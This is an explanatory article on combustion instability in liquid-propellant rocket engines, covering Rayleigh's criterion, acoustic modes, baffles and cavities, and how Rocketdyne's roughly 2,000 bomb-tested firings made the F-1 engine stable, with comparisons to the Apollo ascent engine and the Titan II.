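# Combustion instability in rocket engines and the limits of simulating them before firing

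## What combustion instability is

Combustion instability is a pressure oscillation in a combustion chamber that grows by drawing energy from the heat of the flame. Solid-propellant rockets and ramjets have their own forms of it. In a liquid-propellant rocket engine, the pressure swings can be as large as the chamber pressure itself and can destroy the engine within seconds, sometimes in less than one second. According to *Liquid Motors*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Martinez-Sanchez, eliminating the instability has been one of the largest tasks in every programme to develop a new liquid rocket. Since the 1950s, engineers have done this mainly by firing full-size engines, changing the hardware and firing again.

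### From the pumps to the flame

A liquid-propellant engine burns a fuel, such as kerosene or liquid hydrogen, with an oxidizer, usually liquid oxygen. Pumps force the two liquids into the combustion chamber through the injector, a plate or set of elements with many small openings. The liquids burn in the chamber, and the hot gas leaves through the nozzle and pushes the rocket forward.

In the F-1, the engine of the Saturn V moon rocket's first stage, a 40-megawatt turbine drove pumps that delivered about 980 litres of kerosene and 1,580 litres of liquid oxygen every second (Oefelein and Yang, 1993, *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*). The liquids entered through an injector face one metre across, into gas at 77 times atmospheric pressure and about 3,300 °C. The exhaust carried away about nine gigawatts (half the thrust times the effective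 exhaust speed). If a thousandth of that power went into shaking the gas instead, that would still be nine megawatts.

Liquid propellants burn a short time after they enter the chamber. In *Theory of Combustion Instability in Liquid Propellant Rocket Motors* (1956), Crocco and Cheng described what happens to a small parcel of propellant during that time. It breaks up into droplets, the droplets warm and evaporate, and the vapours of fuel and oxidizer mix. Chemical reaction generally matters only in the last stages and goes quickly once the vapours are hot and well mixed. Crocco and Cheng replaced this gradual process with one number, the time lag. In their model, a parcel does nothing for a few thousandths of a second after injection, then turns into hot gas all at once. They adopted this crude picture because a quantitative description of the intermediate steps was, in their words, "impossible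 at present".

### The feedback loop

Pressure, temperature and gas velocity fluctuate constantly in a rocket's combustion chamber, and much of this is harmless noise. Crocco and Cheng distinguished rough from unstable combustion by whether the fluctuations are correlated. In rough combustion, pressure fluctuations a short distance apart are uncorrelated, so their forces cancel out over a stretch of the chamber wall. In unstable combustion, a regular process such as a sound wave organizes the fluctuations.

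When a sound wave crosses the region where the propellants burn, the gas there becomes denser and hotter as the pressure rises, and it moves back and forth past the droplets. Denser, faster gas breaks up the liquid jets sooner and evaporates the droplets faster. Sideways motion of the gas can also push fuel vapour into a neighbouring stream of oxidizer, or away from it. All of these effects change the time lag.

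When the lag shortens, the burning rate rises because propellant that entered later catches up with propellant that entered earlier. If the lag shrinks by 0.1 millisecond over one millisecond, 1.1 milliseconds' worth of propellant burns in that time, and the heat release rises by a tenth. When the lag lengthens again, the heat release drops below its average. The extra heat released while the lag is shortening makes the gas expand. If the gas is already compressed at that moment, the expansion strengthens the wave, which then disturbs the next droplets more.

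Rayleigh, in *The explanation of certain acoustical phenomena* (1878), is the origin of the rule for when this happens, which engineers call Rayleigh's criterion. Heat that enters the gas at or near the peak of its pressure oscillation drives the oscillation, and heat that enters near the trough damps it. In modern notation, p′ is the departure of the pressure from its mean value p̄, and q′ is the departure of the heat release (per unit of volume and time) from its own mean. The oscillation grows if, over one cycle of period T,

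(γ − 1)/(γ p̄) · ∫∫ p′ q′ dt dV > losses per cycle

The integral runs over the cycle and the volume of the chamber, and γ is the ratio of the gas's two specific heats, about 1.2 in a rocket chamber. The left side is the energy the flame gives to the wave. The losses include sound that escapes through the nozzle, friction at the walls and the drag of the gas on droplets.

The sign of the integral depends on timing. If pressure and heat release both vary as sine waves, the integral is proportional to the cosine of the phase angle between them, so the flame drives the wave when heat release peaks within a quarter of a cycle of the pressure peak, and damps it otherwise. At 1,000 cycles per second (hertz), a quarter of a cycle is 0.25 millisecond, a small fraction of a typical time lag, so the sign is hard to calculate correctly.

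Martinez-Sanchez calculates that one example droplet takes 8.2 milliseconds to evaporate, which is eight full cycles of a 1,000-hertz wave, yet experimenters have reported that droplets of this size can drive such waves. The explanation is that only the part of the delay that responds to pressure or velocity couples to the wave, and Martinez-Sanchez puts that part at a tenth to a fifth of the whole. Engineers use the term "combustion response" for how much, and with what delay, the heat release changes when the pressure or velocity changes.

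Growth eventually levels off into a large, steady oscillation called the limit cycle. What starts the growth depends on the engine and its operating conditions. *Driving Mechanisms for Combustion Instability* (Sirignano, 2014) describes conditions in which every disturbance dies away and others in which ordinary combustion noise is enough to start the oscillation, which is called spontaneous instability. Between them is a range where the engine runs smoothly until a large enough disturbance, such as a rapid start, a temporary injector blockage or a small explosive charge, pushes it past a threshold. This is called triggered instability. Once growth has begun, the flame supplies the energy, so the oscillation can continue after the disturbance ends. An engine that has run smoothly through many firings can therefore still become unstable and destroy itself.

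### Slow and fast oscillations

In the slow kind, called chugging, the pressure rises and falls everywhere in the chamber together. The feedback loop runs through the propellant feed system. When the chamber pressure rises, the pressure difference across the injector shrinks, so less liquid flows through it. After the time lag, less burns. If the delays in the loop add up to about half a period, this shortfall comes when the pressure is already low and lowers it further. For a time lag of around five milliseconds, Crocco and Cheng estimated a frequency of 50 to 100 hertz. These oscillations can also involve the pumps and pipes and, in a variety known as pogo, the structure of the whole rocket. Engineers understand slow oscillations much better than fast ones and can often prevent them through design.

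The fast kind is a sound wave. Its period is comparable to the time sound takes to cross the chamber, so the pressure is high in one place while it is low in another. Engineers call it high-frequency or acoustic instability, and often screech or screaming. The liquid in the feed lines normally cannot respond to an oscillation of a thousand hertz or more, so the feedback that sustains it has to occur inside the chamber, among the sprays and flames. In a hybrid kind, which Martinez-Sanchez calls benign, patches of hotter and cooler gas drift down to the nozzle and produce sound that travels back up the chamber. Most of the difficulty in predicting instability concerns screech.

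Gas in a chamber resonates in certain patterns, like the air in an organ pipe. Each pattern, called an acoustic mode, has its own frequency. In a longitudinal mode, the gas moves back and forth along the length of the chamber. In the simplest longitudinal mode, pressure is high at the injector end when it is low at the nozzle end, and half a cycle later this is reversed.

In the first tangential mode (1T), gas sloshes from side to side across the chamber, like water in a rocking basin. The pressure peaks at one wall while it is lowest at the opposite wall, then the pattern reverses. The pattern can also spin, so that the pressure peak travels around the wall. In a radial mode, the gas moves back and forth between the axis and the wall, and the pressure is high at the center when it is low at the wall. Higher modes divide the chamber into more regions of high and low pressure, and modes of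 different families can combine.

In *Stabilizing Effects of Several Injector Face Baffle Configurations on Screech*, Hannum, Bloomer and Goelz calculated that a hydrogen-oxygen chamber 27 centimetres wide and 46 long would resonate at roughly 2,000 hertz in its first longitudinal mode, 3,500 in its first tangential mode and 7,000 in its first radial mode. When the engine became unstable, it screeched at 3,200 hertz, which they identified as the first tangential mode. The pressure swing from peak to trough was about 40% of the chamber pressure.

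### What it does to an engine

Tangential modes do the worst damage. A thin layer of slower gas normally lies along the chamber wall and shields it from the full heat of the flame. The sideways sloshing of a tangential mode completely disrupts that layer near the injector, so more heat reaches the metal and the engine can fail within seconds. The pressure on the walls, which averages out in ordinary rough combustion, no longer does, so the whole engine shakes. Crocco and Cheng mention severe vibration, interference with controls and safety devices, broken parts and burnt-through walls. In early tests of the F-1, instability burned the injector faces.

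### Remedies

Designers can shift Rayleigh's balance towards stability by weakening the link between flame and wave or by taking more energy out of the wave. NASA's *Liquid Rocket Engine Combustion Stabilization Devices* (1974) assigns baffles to the first purpose and acoustic absorbers to the second.

A baffle is a wall that stands on the injector face and divides the region near it into compartments. Why baffles suppress instability is not fully settled. Hannum and colleagues listed four explanations that were then current. Small compartments have higher natural frequencies than the whole chamber, which may keep the burning region from resonating with the chamber's modes. The extra surface adds friction. The walls also keep sideways gas flow from disturbing the local mixture of fuel and oxidizer, and they obstruct the path of the wave.

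The three engineers then tried 17 baffle designs in 94 firings. Cold hydrogen made their engine more prone to screech, so they rated each design by how far they could lower the hydrogen temperature before screech began. With no baffle, the limit was 72 kelvin at a typical mixture. A four-spoke baffle 2.5 centimetres long lowered it to about 47 kelvin, and baffles 5.1 centimetres long kept the engine stable down to 31 kelvin, the coldest the test stand could supply. During one run, a long baffle burned back to about 4.1 centimetres and the engine became unstable. A designer can learn from such results which baffle suits that engine, but not which of the four explanations is right.

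The usual absorbers are acoustic cavities, recesses that open into the chamber, usually around the edge of the injector. They are sized so that the gas inside resonates at the frequency of the troublesome mode. The wave drives gas in and out of the openings, where friction and eddies turn its energy into heat. A cavity works well only near its own frequency, which shifts with the temperature of the gas inside, so a designer has to know both the mode and the temperature. *Space shuttle maneuvering engine reusable thrust chamber program* describes using analysis and bench-top acoustic models to design the cavities for the Space Shuttle's orbital manoeuvring engines, and full-scale firings to rate the stability they gave.

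A larger pressure drop across the injector helps against chugging because it makes the inflow less sensitive to changes in chamber pressure. Let Δ be the pressure drop divided by the chamber pressure. Flow through an opening varies as the square root of the pressure drop, so a 1% rise in chamber pressure reduces the inflow by 1/(2Δ) per cent. The same rise increases the outflow through the nozzle by 1%, which always works against the disturbance. If Δ is more than one half, the inflow changes by less than the outflow, and in Martinez-Sanchez's simple model of chamber and injector, no time lag can make the oscillation grow.

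Such a large drop would require too much pressure from the pumps, so designers commonly settle for about 0.2 and rely on favourable timing. Oefelein and Yang put Δ in the F-1 at about 0.08 on the fuel side and 0.27 on the oxygen side. Throttling makes the problem worse by lowering Δ. With fixed openings, the pressure drop falls as the square of the flow while the chamber pressure falls in proportion to it, so halving the thrust halves Δ.

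### Why fire the engine?

A hot-fire test runs an engine, or only its thrust chamber, on a test stand with burning propellants. This may be enough to reveal spontaneous instability. To test for triggered instability, engineers use a bomb test, in which they set off a small charge in the chamber during a firing and watch whether the oscillation dies out. The time the engine takes to return to steady combustion is called the damp time. The charge F-1 engineers settled on held 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram. It went off within about a second of the engine reaching full operation, and the first pressure jump was about as large as the chamber pressure. An engine that recovers from a large disturbance has dynamic stability, which is a stronger property than running smoothly when undisturbed.

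All of this is expensive and happens only after the hardware has been built. Yet in 1993 Oefelein and Yang judged data from full-scale engine tests to be the largest and most reliable source of information for designing better combustion devices. In 2005, when far more computing power was available, Martinez-Sanchez found the progress in simulation promising but not yet sufficient for reliably designing an engine against high-frequency instability before firing it.

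The physics of the loop is well understood, and Rayleigh's criterion is well over a century old. Sirignano notes that linear theory gives a chamber's acoustic modes and their frequencies. The heat release in Rayleigh's integral is harder to predict, because it depends on how thousands of sprays break up, evaporate and mix while the gas around them oscillates, and on when these processes happen, to a fraction of a millisecond. This may be why designers still fire an engine to find out whether it is stable, and it raises the question of whether a good enough model could replace those tests.

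## How full-scale firings made the F-1 engine stable

Between January 1959 and May 1960, Rocketdyne fired full-size F-1 injectors 44 times in cheap, heavy test hardware, at about two thirds of the finished engine's thrust. Twenty of these firings became unstable spontaneously. According to Oefelein and Yang, who combined the available test records into one database, the pressure swings were well above the mean chamber pressure. The injector face burned in all twenty, and the erosion patterns suggested that gas had moved strongly inwards or outwards across it.

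Rocketdyne based its next injectors on those of the H-1, a smaller engine it was developing at the same time, which had performed better. An F-1 first ran at full thrust for its full duration on 26 May 1962. A month later, an instability blew both fuel lines off an engine, and the oxygen still flowing burned up the rest. McCutcheon (2021), in *The Rocketdyne F-1 Engine*, counts ten more such episodes, two of which destroyed the engine. NASA had no alternative to the F-1 for reaching the moon.

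In October 1962, Rocketdyne began an all-out effort called Project First. Rocketdyne's *History*, a series of quarterly reports on the work, lists two aims: to deliver a dynamically stable F-1 on schedule, and to find out which features of design and operation make liquid-propellant engines dynamically stable in general. By 1966 the engineers had achieved the first aim, but only part of the second.

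### Counting the tests

Rocketdyne ran about 3,200 full-scale tests while developing the F-1. About 2,000 of them were part of Project First, which ended in September 1966 and covered 14 injection patterns and 15 baffle layouts. Popular accounts can give different totals because some count all of these tests and others count only those in Project First.

Accounts can also differ over what counts as a "design". McCutcheon writes of 2,000 tests on 210 injector designs. That figure is 14 times 15, the number of combinations if engineers had tried every pattern with every baffle layout. McCutcheon and Oefelein and Yang both print a tally that lists only 32 combinations, with entries adding up to 1,976 tests. However, engineers changed hole sizes, angles and flows many times within a single pattern, so there were many more than 32 distinct injectors. About nine tenths of the tests used the 5U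 pattern or its close variant, both with the same size of baffle.

Many of the tests used no bomb. For one family of late injectors, Oefelein and Yang list 431 tests that gave a combustion efficiency and 235 that gave a damp time.

### Three injectors to start from

The face of an F-1 injector had concentric rings of holes that alternated between fuel and oxidizer. In the 5U pattern, the fuel holes were grouped in pairs and the oxidizer holes in threes. The jets from each group were angled to collide a short distance from the face. The collision flattened them into a fan-shaped sheet, which broke up into drops. Each fuel fan then mixed with the oxidizer fans beside it.

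Project First began with three injectors that had looked the most promising in earlier tests.

| Injector | Baffle | Frequency | Pressure swing, as a share of mean chamber pressure | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5U, flat-faced | none | 538 Hz | 150% | 15 |
| 5U, baffled | 13 compartments, 7.6 cm long | 460 Hz | 65% | 39 |
| Double-row cluster | 13 compartments, 7.6 cm long | 454 Hz | 400% | 7 |

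All three became unstable spontaneously, in a first tangential mode that spun around the chamber, and stayed unstable until the operators cut off the propellants. Pressure cannot fall below zero, so a 400% swing means that it briefly peaked at several times the mean.

The two 5U injectors were nearly identical except that one had a baffle and the other had a flat face. The baffle reduced the pressure swings enough to make serious damage less likely, but the baffled injector became unstable on its own more often than the flat one. Rocketdyne recorded that in late 1962 the flat-faced version seemed more promising and the value of baffles was in dispute. The engineers eventually put most of their effort into the baffled 5U, largely because the engine was more likely to survive its tests with that injector.

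### What theory had to offer in 1962

The committee in charge of Project First spent its first months collecting explanations, starting with a list of 18 possible causes that ranged from the stiffness of the nozzle to gas pockets in the feed system. It then invited outside specialists, who disagreed about basic matters. Richard Priem of NASA's Lewis Research Center considered all rocket engines essentially unstable and thought that isolating the feed system would solve nothing. David Harrje of Princeton considered the rate of evaporation the most important factor and was sure that baffles would eliminate the tangential mode. Donald Bartz and Jack Rupe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory doubted that the oscillation was acoustic and pictured a detonation front moving around the chamber. E. S. Starkman of Berkeley, who worked on piston engines, thought the problem resembled knock in diesels and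 suggested putting additives in the fuel.

The advisers disagreed even about where the propellants should burn. A group within Rocketdyne argued that burning them closer to the injector face makes an engine more stable. It based this on 12 earlier full-scale injectors, five of which it classed as dynamically stable after two-second tests. It recommended closely spaced holes and steeply angled jets, with fuel and oxidizer jets colliding at the same distance from the face. Other advisers wanted to spread the burning along the chamber. Later firings contradicted the Rocketdyne group on both where the propellants should burn and how the fuel jets should be angled.

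Late in 1962 the committee condensed all this into six requirements for a stable injector. The design should prevent leaks, isolate the feed system from the combustion, isolate combustion radially, control how combustion is distributed along the chamber, eliminate random points of ignition, and control the chemistry. Committee members called these requirements "platitudes", because no test had yet proved them and theory did not adequately support them. Designers could use them to decide what kind of change to try, but not to choose the size or angle of a hole.

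### The bomb as a measuring instrument

An engineer learns little from a smooth firing of a new injector if the old one also ran smoothly most of the time. In a bomb test, engineers set off a small explosive charge in the chamber during the firing and measure the damp time, which is how long the resulting pressure oscillations take to die out. Damp time can differ tenfold between two injectors that both run smoothly when undisturbed, so engineers can tell within a few firings whether a change has helped.

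Engineers took some time to settle on a standard disturbance. In 1962 Rocketdyne used 50-grain bombs, and the committee thought damp times were still too long to justify a rating system. Rocketdyne also tried sending a sharp pressure pulse through the fuel supply, using a device that had worked well on the H-1. In four F-1 firings, the pulse disturbed the chamber pressure by only about a twentieth, and none of the firings became unstable.

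The standard bomb became a 13.5-grain charge, mounted at the side of the chamber in a 15-centimetre case that wore away in the heat. McCutcheon says instead that the bomb was near the centre of the injector. The side is the better place to provoke a first tangential mode, because that mode's pressure swings are largest at the wall and vanish on the axis.

The engineers also tested the bombs themselves. They photographed explosions at up to 440,000 frames per second and calculated the strength of the shock from its speed, according to the late-1964 volume of Rocketdyne's *History*. Two experimental bombs, designed to throw less shrapnel, failed because heat did not reliably set off their plastic-shelled blasting caps.

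In its flight rating demonstration in late 1964, the engine had to recover within 100 milliseconds. The flight-qualified engine had to recover within 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles of a 500-hertz oscillation. But recovery times varied widely. With bombs of the same size, one injector recovered in 10 milliseconds on one occasion and 530 on another, so an average over three or four firings is only a rough guide.

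### Delaying the fuel

Engineers began by changing the plumbing. They suspected that unsteady flow in the injector's passages was setting off the oscillations, so they installed dams and flow diverters to steady it. After an explosion in December 1962, in which flame had travelled behind the injector face, they added flame arresters. Rocketdyne's staff called some of this hardware "Kitchen Sink" devices.

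These devices made spontaneous instability much rarer, but an injector disturbed by a bomb still did not recover. Other changes later made the injector dynamically stable, so the two kinds of instability had responded to different fixes. After a redesign also smoothed the oxidizer's path into the injector, the engineers removed all the devices.

Injectors first began to recover from bombs when the engineers made the fuel burn later. Experiments at Princeton had suggested that a spinning wave sustains itself near the injector face because sideways gas motion shifts the fuel fans relative to the oxidizer fans. Oxygen vapour is unevenly spread there, so the shift changes how fast the fuel burns. Farther down the chamber, the vapour is more uniform and the shift has little effect. Tests with a small rocket motor at Princeton had also shown that larger fuel holes moved the burning downstream and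 made tangential oscillations less common.

Rocketdyne applied this to the baffled 5U injector. It enlarged the fuel holes from 4.04 to 7.14 millimetres and then to 8.89 while keeping the total flow constant, which slowed the fuel from 46 metres per second to 16 and then to 11. Thick, slow jets break up into larger drops, which take longer to evaporate. Before the change, the injector had never recovered from an oscillation. It recovered in 420 milliseconds on average with the 7.14-millimetre holes and in 200 with the 8.89-millimetre holes, though the scatter was nearly as large as the averages.

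Enlarging the holes in another baffled injector from 4.22 to 5.79 millimetres allowed it to recover from bombs in an average of 183 milliseconds; it, too, had not recovered at all before the change. In June 1963 Rocketdyne adopted the larger holes for the injector that was to undergo preliminary flight rating tests, without first looking for the best injection speed. That injector ran for 11,040 seconds with no spontaneous instability, but it still did not recover consistently from bombs.

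Engineers next reduced the angle between the fuel jets and the chamber's axis from 20 degrees to 15. The oxidizer jets were also at 20 degrees, so the fuel collisions and oxidizer collisions had happened in the same plane. The change moved the fuel collisions farther downstream. The average damp time fell from 183 milliseconds to 27, and the longest was 50.

Part of that improvement must have come from the slower fuel in the new injector, which moved at 17 metres per second instead of 23. The angles can be compared more fairly at 46 metres per second, where injectors with 20-degree fuel jets had never recovered and the one with 15-degree jets recovered in 149 milliseconds on average. So the smaller angle helped by itself, but much less than the two changes together.

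### Faster oxidizer

Engineers next varied the speed of the liquid oxygen jets. From firings at 42 and 52 metres per second, they extrapolated that an injector with jets faster than about 61 metres per second would consistently recover in under 10 milliseconds. To reach that speed, they replaced the groups of three oxidizer holes with pairs, a pattern they called the modified 5U. At 68.5 metres per second, the new injector recovered from all six bombs in 14 milliseconds or less. The extrapolation was close, although it relied on no theory of why speed should matter.

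The fast jets raised the pressure drop on the oxidizer side to about 50 atmospheres, roughly twice its earlier value, and lowered combustion efficiency because they carried the burning too far down the chamber. The engineers therefore examined the oxidizer's speed along the chamber and its sideways speed separately. They held the speed along the chamber at 38 metres per second and used a steeper jet angle to raise the sideways speed from 14 to 21 metres per second. The average damp time fell from 35 milliseconds to 9. The steeper angle also caused a new, weaker oscillation that the engineers called buzz.

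The flight engine kept little of this. Its oxidizer jets moved at 40.5 metres per second, slower than in the 1963 injector, and most of them were angled at the original 20 degrees. The engineers also compared two injectors that differed only in fuel-side pressure drop. Over nine bomb tests each, the average damp time was 40 milliseconds with the higher drop and 108 with the lower. They concluded that a dynamically stable injector needed a high fuel-side drop, large fuel holes and a delayed collision of the fuel jets. Yet the injector they chose for the flight rating tests had a lower drop than either of the two. The rule held for the injectors they had compared, but other changes later made a high drop unnecessary.

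### Tilting the sprays away from the baffles

Engineers did keep the steeper oxidizer angle next to the baffles. Sprays that hit a wall mix faster there and concentrate more propellant in a small space, which helps a strong pressure wave form. In the pairs of oxidizer holes beside the radial baffles, engineers increased the angle of the hole nearer the baffle from 20 to 28.2 degrees, which tilted the spray away from the baffle.

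On the 1963 injector, the tilt reduced the average damp time from 16 milliseconds to 6. On a later injector, it reduced the average from 24 milliseconds to about 10. In the tests that settled the design for the flight rating tests, damp times fell from about 60 milliseconds before the change to under 13 after it. Oefelein and Yang call this the factor most responsible for the excellent stability of that design.

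Other records of the same design are less favorable. Oefelein and Yang's own specifications for it give an average damp time of 46 milliseconds over seven tests. In October and November 1964, Rocketdyne recorded 14 bomb disturbances on injectors of this configuration, with damp times from 8 milliseconds to more than 400. Some of the earlier averages left out repeated surges after the bomb, which may explain part of the difference. The tilt probably helped, since it did so on several injectors, but the 13-millisecond figure applies only to one set of tests.

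Similar changes had effects that would have been hard to guess. When engineers removed the oxidizer jets beside the baffles altogether, the 1963 injector's average damp time rose to 132 milliseconds. Widening the gap between the chamber wall and the outermost jets from 18 to 90 millimetres reduced another injector's average damp time from 165 milliseconds to 7, but lowered performance too much to be used.

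### Flat chambers and smaller engines

Engineers could not tell from a damp time what the sprays and flames were doing, so Rocketdyne cut windows into full-size chambers and also fired flat, "two-dimensional" ones. The low-pressure version of the flat chamber had transparent walls and ran at no more than about 34 atmospheres, less than half the F-1's pressure. The committee decided from the outset to use it to find principles rather than as a model of the F-1. By June 1963 engineers had a high-pressure version that ran at close to the F-1's pressure. It was in effect a slice of the F-1's chamber from the axis to the wall.

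In one early test in a flat chamber, engineers deliberately left a gap through which propellant could seep along a baffle, then set off a bomb. The resulting oscillation did not die out, which was consistent with the requirement that injectors not leak.

Tests in the low-pressure chamber also gave evidence that sprays like the F-1's formed layers, some rich in fuel and others in oxygen. Measurements on single sets of F-1 jets supported this by showing that the colliding fans drove fuel and oxidizer apart, leaving a zone that almost no fuel entered. When a sound wave moves such layers back and forth past an evaporating drop, the mixture around the drop keeps changing, so the drop's burning rate rises and falls.

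High-speed films from the high-pressure chamber showed which drop sizes could survive in the moving gas, and engineers combined the films with evaporation calculations. In one calculation, all the oxygen evaporated within 8 to 13 centimetres of the injector, while a fifth of the fuel was still liquid after 30 centimetres. The real distances were probably shorter, because the calculation left out the further break-up of drops in fast-moving gas.

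From this work and the full-scale firings, Oefelein and Yang distinguish three regions. Next to the injector face, sideways motion shifts the spray fans. From there to about 25 centimetres, fuel drops break up and evaporate. Beyond that, layers of fuel and oxygen vapour are still mixing. This explains in general terms why delaying the fuel helped, since the delay moved heat release out of the most sensitive region, but it does not give a damp time for any particular injector.

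A flat slice also cannot reproduce the F-1's most troublesome motion, a wave spinning around the chamber's axis, because it includes only one side of that axis. Rocketdyne therefore used the complete H-1 engine as a second stand-in. Firings of the H-1 confirmed that large fuel holes and a high ratio of oxidizer speed to fuel speed improved stability, and that the outer part of the injector was especially sensitive. Rocketdyne also tested two chemical additives, an idea from 1962, and found no appreciable effect on stability or performance in a limited set of firings.

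### Resurging and buzz

Enlarging the fuel holes had caused a new problem, which engineers called resurging. In every bomb test of an injector with enlarged holes, the pressure surged repeatedly after the first disturbance, at irregular intervals equivalent to roughly 100 to 160 surges per second. Although the acoustic mode was now well damped, each surge set off a new 500-hertz oscillation, which often died away completely before the next surge.

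The committee had noticed repeated surges in F-1 and H-1 records in 1962 and attributed them to "globs" of unburned propellant exploding downstream of the injector. The explanation that later prevailed was similar. Part of the fuel ran down the chamber wall in a liquid film that cooled it. The wave from a bomb disturbed the film and threw pockets of fuel into the flames, where they burned suddenly and made another wave. Engineers reduced the film from 10.9% of the fuel to 4.6%. Resurging became much less common, and the engine became more efficient because it wasted less fuel on the wall.

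Rocketdyne had also tried to solve the problem by calculation. In 1964 its analysts extended a mathematical model of the surges to include parts of the oxygen supply system. With the injector then in use, the model was marginally unstable at 150 hertz, and the analysts recommended raising the oxidizer pressure drop to 26 atmospheres. A modified injector reached 24 atmospheres, but the resurging persisted. This was not quite a fair test because the pressure drop was below the recommended value, but it gave engineers little reason to trust the model.

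Buzz was a smooth, weak oscillation at about 500 hertz that started by itself and seldom did damage, but in an injector with poor damping it could set off a destructive wave. Buzz had the frequency and pattern of the first tangential mode, and engineers at first treated it as a mild form of that mode. If that were right, longer baffles should have weakened it, but they had little effect in either the full-size chambers or the flat chamber.

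In one firing of the flat chamber in late 1964, the buzz lasted for the whole half second of full operation, at about 820 hertz, with pressure swings of nearly a fifth of the chamber pressure. A bomb set off during the same firing produced a disturbance that died out within 7 milliseconds, so a chamber could evidently damp a large disturbance quickly and still buzz.

Engineers found that the buzz was more common with steeper oxidizer jets, and with oxidizer holes in pairs instead of threes. Tilting the sprays away from the baffles reduced it. Small metal dividers in the oxidizer passages of one injector also reduced it, and the buzz returned when engineers took them out. The injector version for the flight rating tests had 270 of these dividers.

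Films of water jets suggested a possible cause of the buzz. Where two jets collided, waves spread through the fan of spray, and like the buzz, they were stronger at steeper angles. Another hypothesis was that the oxygen evaporated so quickly that hot gas, which normally circulates steadily between the sprays, circulated in pulses. To make the flame depend less on this circulation, engineers drilled 146 extra pairs of holes, with one hole in each pair for fuel and the other for oxidizer. The buzz weakened but did not stop. Oefelein and Yang call the work on it only moderately successful and give no settled explanation.

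### The price in performance

By 1963, Rocketdyne had an injector with short damp times. Its engineers put a sloping ring into the corner between the injector face and the chamber wall, where waves reflect, and added a three-compartment baffle. In 25 tests, this design recovered from bombs in under 20 milliseconds. But its specific impulse, the number of seconds for which one kilogram of propellant can supply one kilogram of thrust, was only 239 seconds, and the engine needed 260. The flat-faced 5U injector reached 261 seconds but had no dynamic stability. The baffled version reached only 252 seconds because it used some of its fuel to cool the baffles.

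Much of the later work went into recovering performance without losing stability. Reducing the fuel on the chamber wall and slowing the oxidizer brought the specific impulse to 264.5 seconds in the flight rating version. The engineers completed the stability demonstrations for flight qualification by November 1965 and concentrated until September 1966 on distributing the propellants more evenly across the injector.

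Engineers varied the hole sizes in an experimental injector called X033 to even out the mixture, and its combustion efficiency rose from 91.2% to 92.9%. In its third test, a bomb started an oscillation that lasted until the engine shut down. Oefelein and Yang take this as a sign of a trade-off between stability and performance. Rocketdyne's report for late 1964 suggests another reason for the oscillation, which is that X033's oxidizer sprays did not tilt away from the baffles.

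The flight injector combined tilted sprays with a more even flow, and reached a specific impulse of 265.4 seconds. Rocketdyne ran engines with this injector 703 times at rated thrust, for a total of 61,564 seconds. These were engine tests of every kind, including some in which no bomb was set off to disturb the combustion. A separate study of the engine's limits measured damp times in 14 tests at different mixture ratios and 20 at different chamber pressures. The engine recovered faster at its normal operating point than away from it. By McCutcheon's count, all 65 F-1s that flew worked, though how much a run of successes proves depends on its length and on what could have gone wrong.

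### What the baffles did

No F-1 injector without baffles ever became dynamically stable. The Project First tally includes fewer than 30 firings of these flat-faced injectors, which would be weak evidence by itself. But engineers also tried the changes that had worked on baffled injectors: enlarging the fuel holes, delaying the collision of the fuel jets, widening the gap at the wall and fitting the sloping ring. None of these made a flat-faced injector recover from a bomb. Flat-faced H-1 injectors failed in the same way.

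It is less clear why the baffles worked. In the final F-1, most of the burning took place beyond the tips of the 7.6-centimetre baffles, so they cannot have worked simply by enclosing the flame. Oefelein and Yang suggest that the baffles sheltered the sprays near the injector face, weakened the wave farther down the chamber, or both. Another conjecture was that the baffles protected small pockets of circulating hot gas that kept the rest of the flame burning.

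Rocketdyne also sent waves across a shallow tank of water, past models of two differently shaped baffles. The wave heights were nearly the same for both shapes, and strong eddies formed at the baffle tips. Eddies take energy from a wave, so this fits the idea that baffles add damping, but the tank had no flame, so the test could not show whether baffles change how a flame responds to waves.

Engineers also tried baffles with 4, 9, 21 and 53 compartments in place of the usual 13. Adding compartments consistently lowered the frequency and size of the oscillation, perhaps because the gas had to travel farther around the baffle tips. The number of compartments had no consistent effect on damp time, but the evidence for this is weak. On the modified 5U pattern, engineers tested the four alternative layouts only 12 times in total, compared with more than 1,300 times for the 13-compartment baffle.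 Damp times could vary fiftyfold on a single injector, so 12 tests could easily have missed a real effect. Rocketdyne kept the 13-compartment baffle, which it had already tuned the rest of the injector around.

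## Firings and flights of other engines, and what a stability test proves

Two companies fired versions of the engine that lifted Apollo astronauts off the moon more than 1,300 times while trying to cure its instability, according to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021). That engine had about a four-hundredth of the F-1's thrust, so the F-1's 2,000-test campaign was probably not a special case, even though the F-1 was exceptionally large and its first injectors became unstable without any provocation.

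### The lunar module's ascent engine

Bell Aerospace kept the ascent engine simple because a crew on the moon had no other way to leave. The engine's first injector had no baffles. According to Harmon, in *Remembering the Giants*, the engine became unstable as soon as Bell set off a bomb in the chamber. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, adds that the problem was discovered only after NASA's Houston centre belatedly tightened its standards, and that the oscillations damaged the engine's structure.

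Bell then fitted baffles to the ascent engine. No F-1 had ever become dynamically stable without baffles, but the ascent engine still did not recover reliably. NASA brought in Rocketdyne to develop a backup injector, and eventually flew it in Bell's engine.

Harmon suspects that Bell was slow to accept that it had a design problem. Bell had little test hardware in the early years, so when combustion went wrong, its engineers could blame a manufacturing fault in that unit. Harmon worked for Bell's rival, Rocketdyne, and bases this impression on NASA's documents. Still, an engineer with only one or two injectors to fire cannot easily tell whether the design is at fault or just the unit being tested.

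### The Titan II's second stage

NASA chose the Titan II, an Air Force missile, to launch its two-man Gemini spacecraft. The missile's second-stage engine sometimes became unstable when it started on the ground, but no instability had appeared in flight. *From Dealer of Death to Guardian of Life*, a history of the Titan II's conversion, describes the engine as "statistically stable" but not stable enough to carry people.

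In October 1963 the engine's maker, Aerojet-General, began an 18-month programme to redesign the injector. It cost the Air Force about $13 million, according to *Gemini Rising*, a chapter of NASA's history of the project. Members of the F-1 stability committee advised on the work. Aerojet's engineers soon learned that the shock of starting was the main trigger of the instability. Solid-propellant cartridges started the engine, and the shock was milder when their pressure stayed above a certain minimum. Keeping the cartridges warm reduced the shock even more.

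Warm cartridges made a dangerous disturbance less likely but did not help the engine recover from one. Only the redesigned injector did that, and it was ready for just the last six of the twelve Gemini launchers. NASA justified flying the first six with the old injector partly by the warm cartridges and partly by the record of flights without instability, an argument that *Gemini Rising* calls "somewhat specious".

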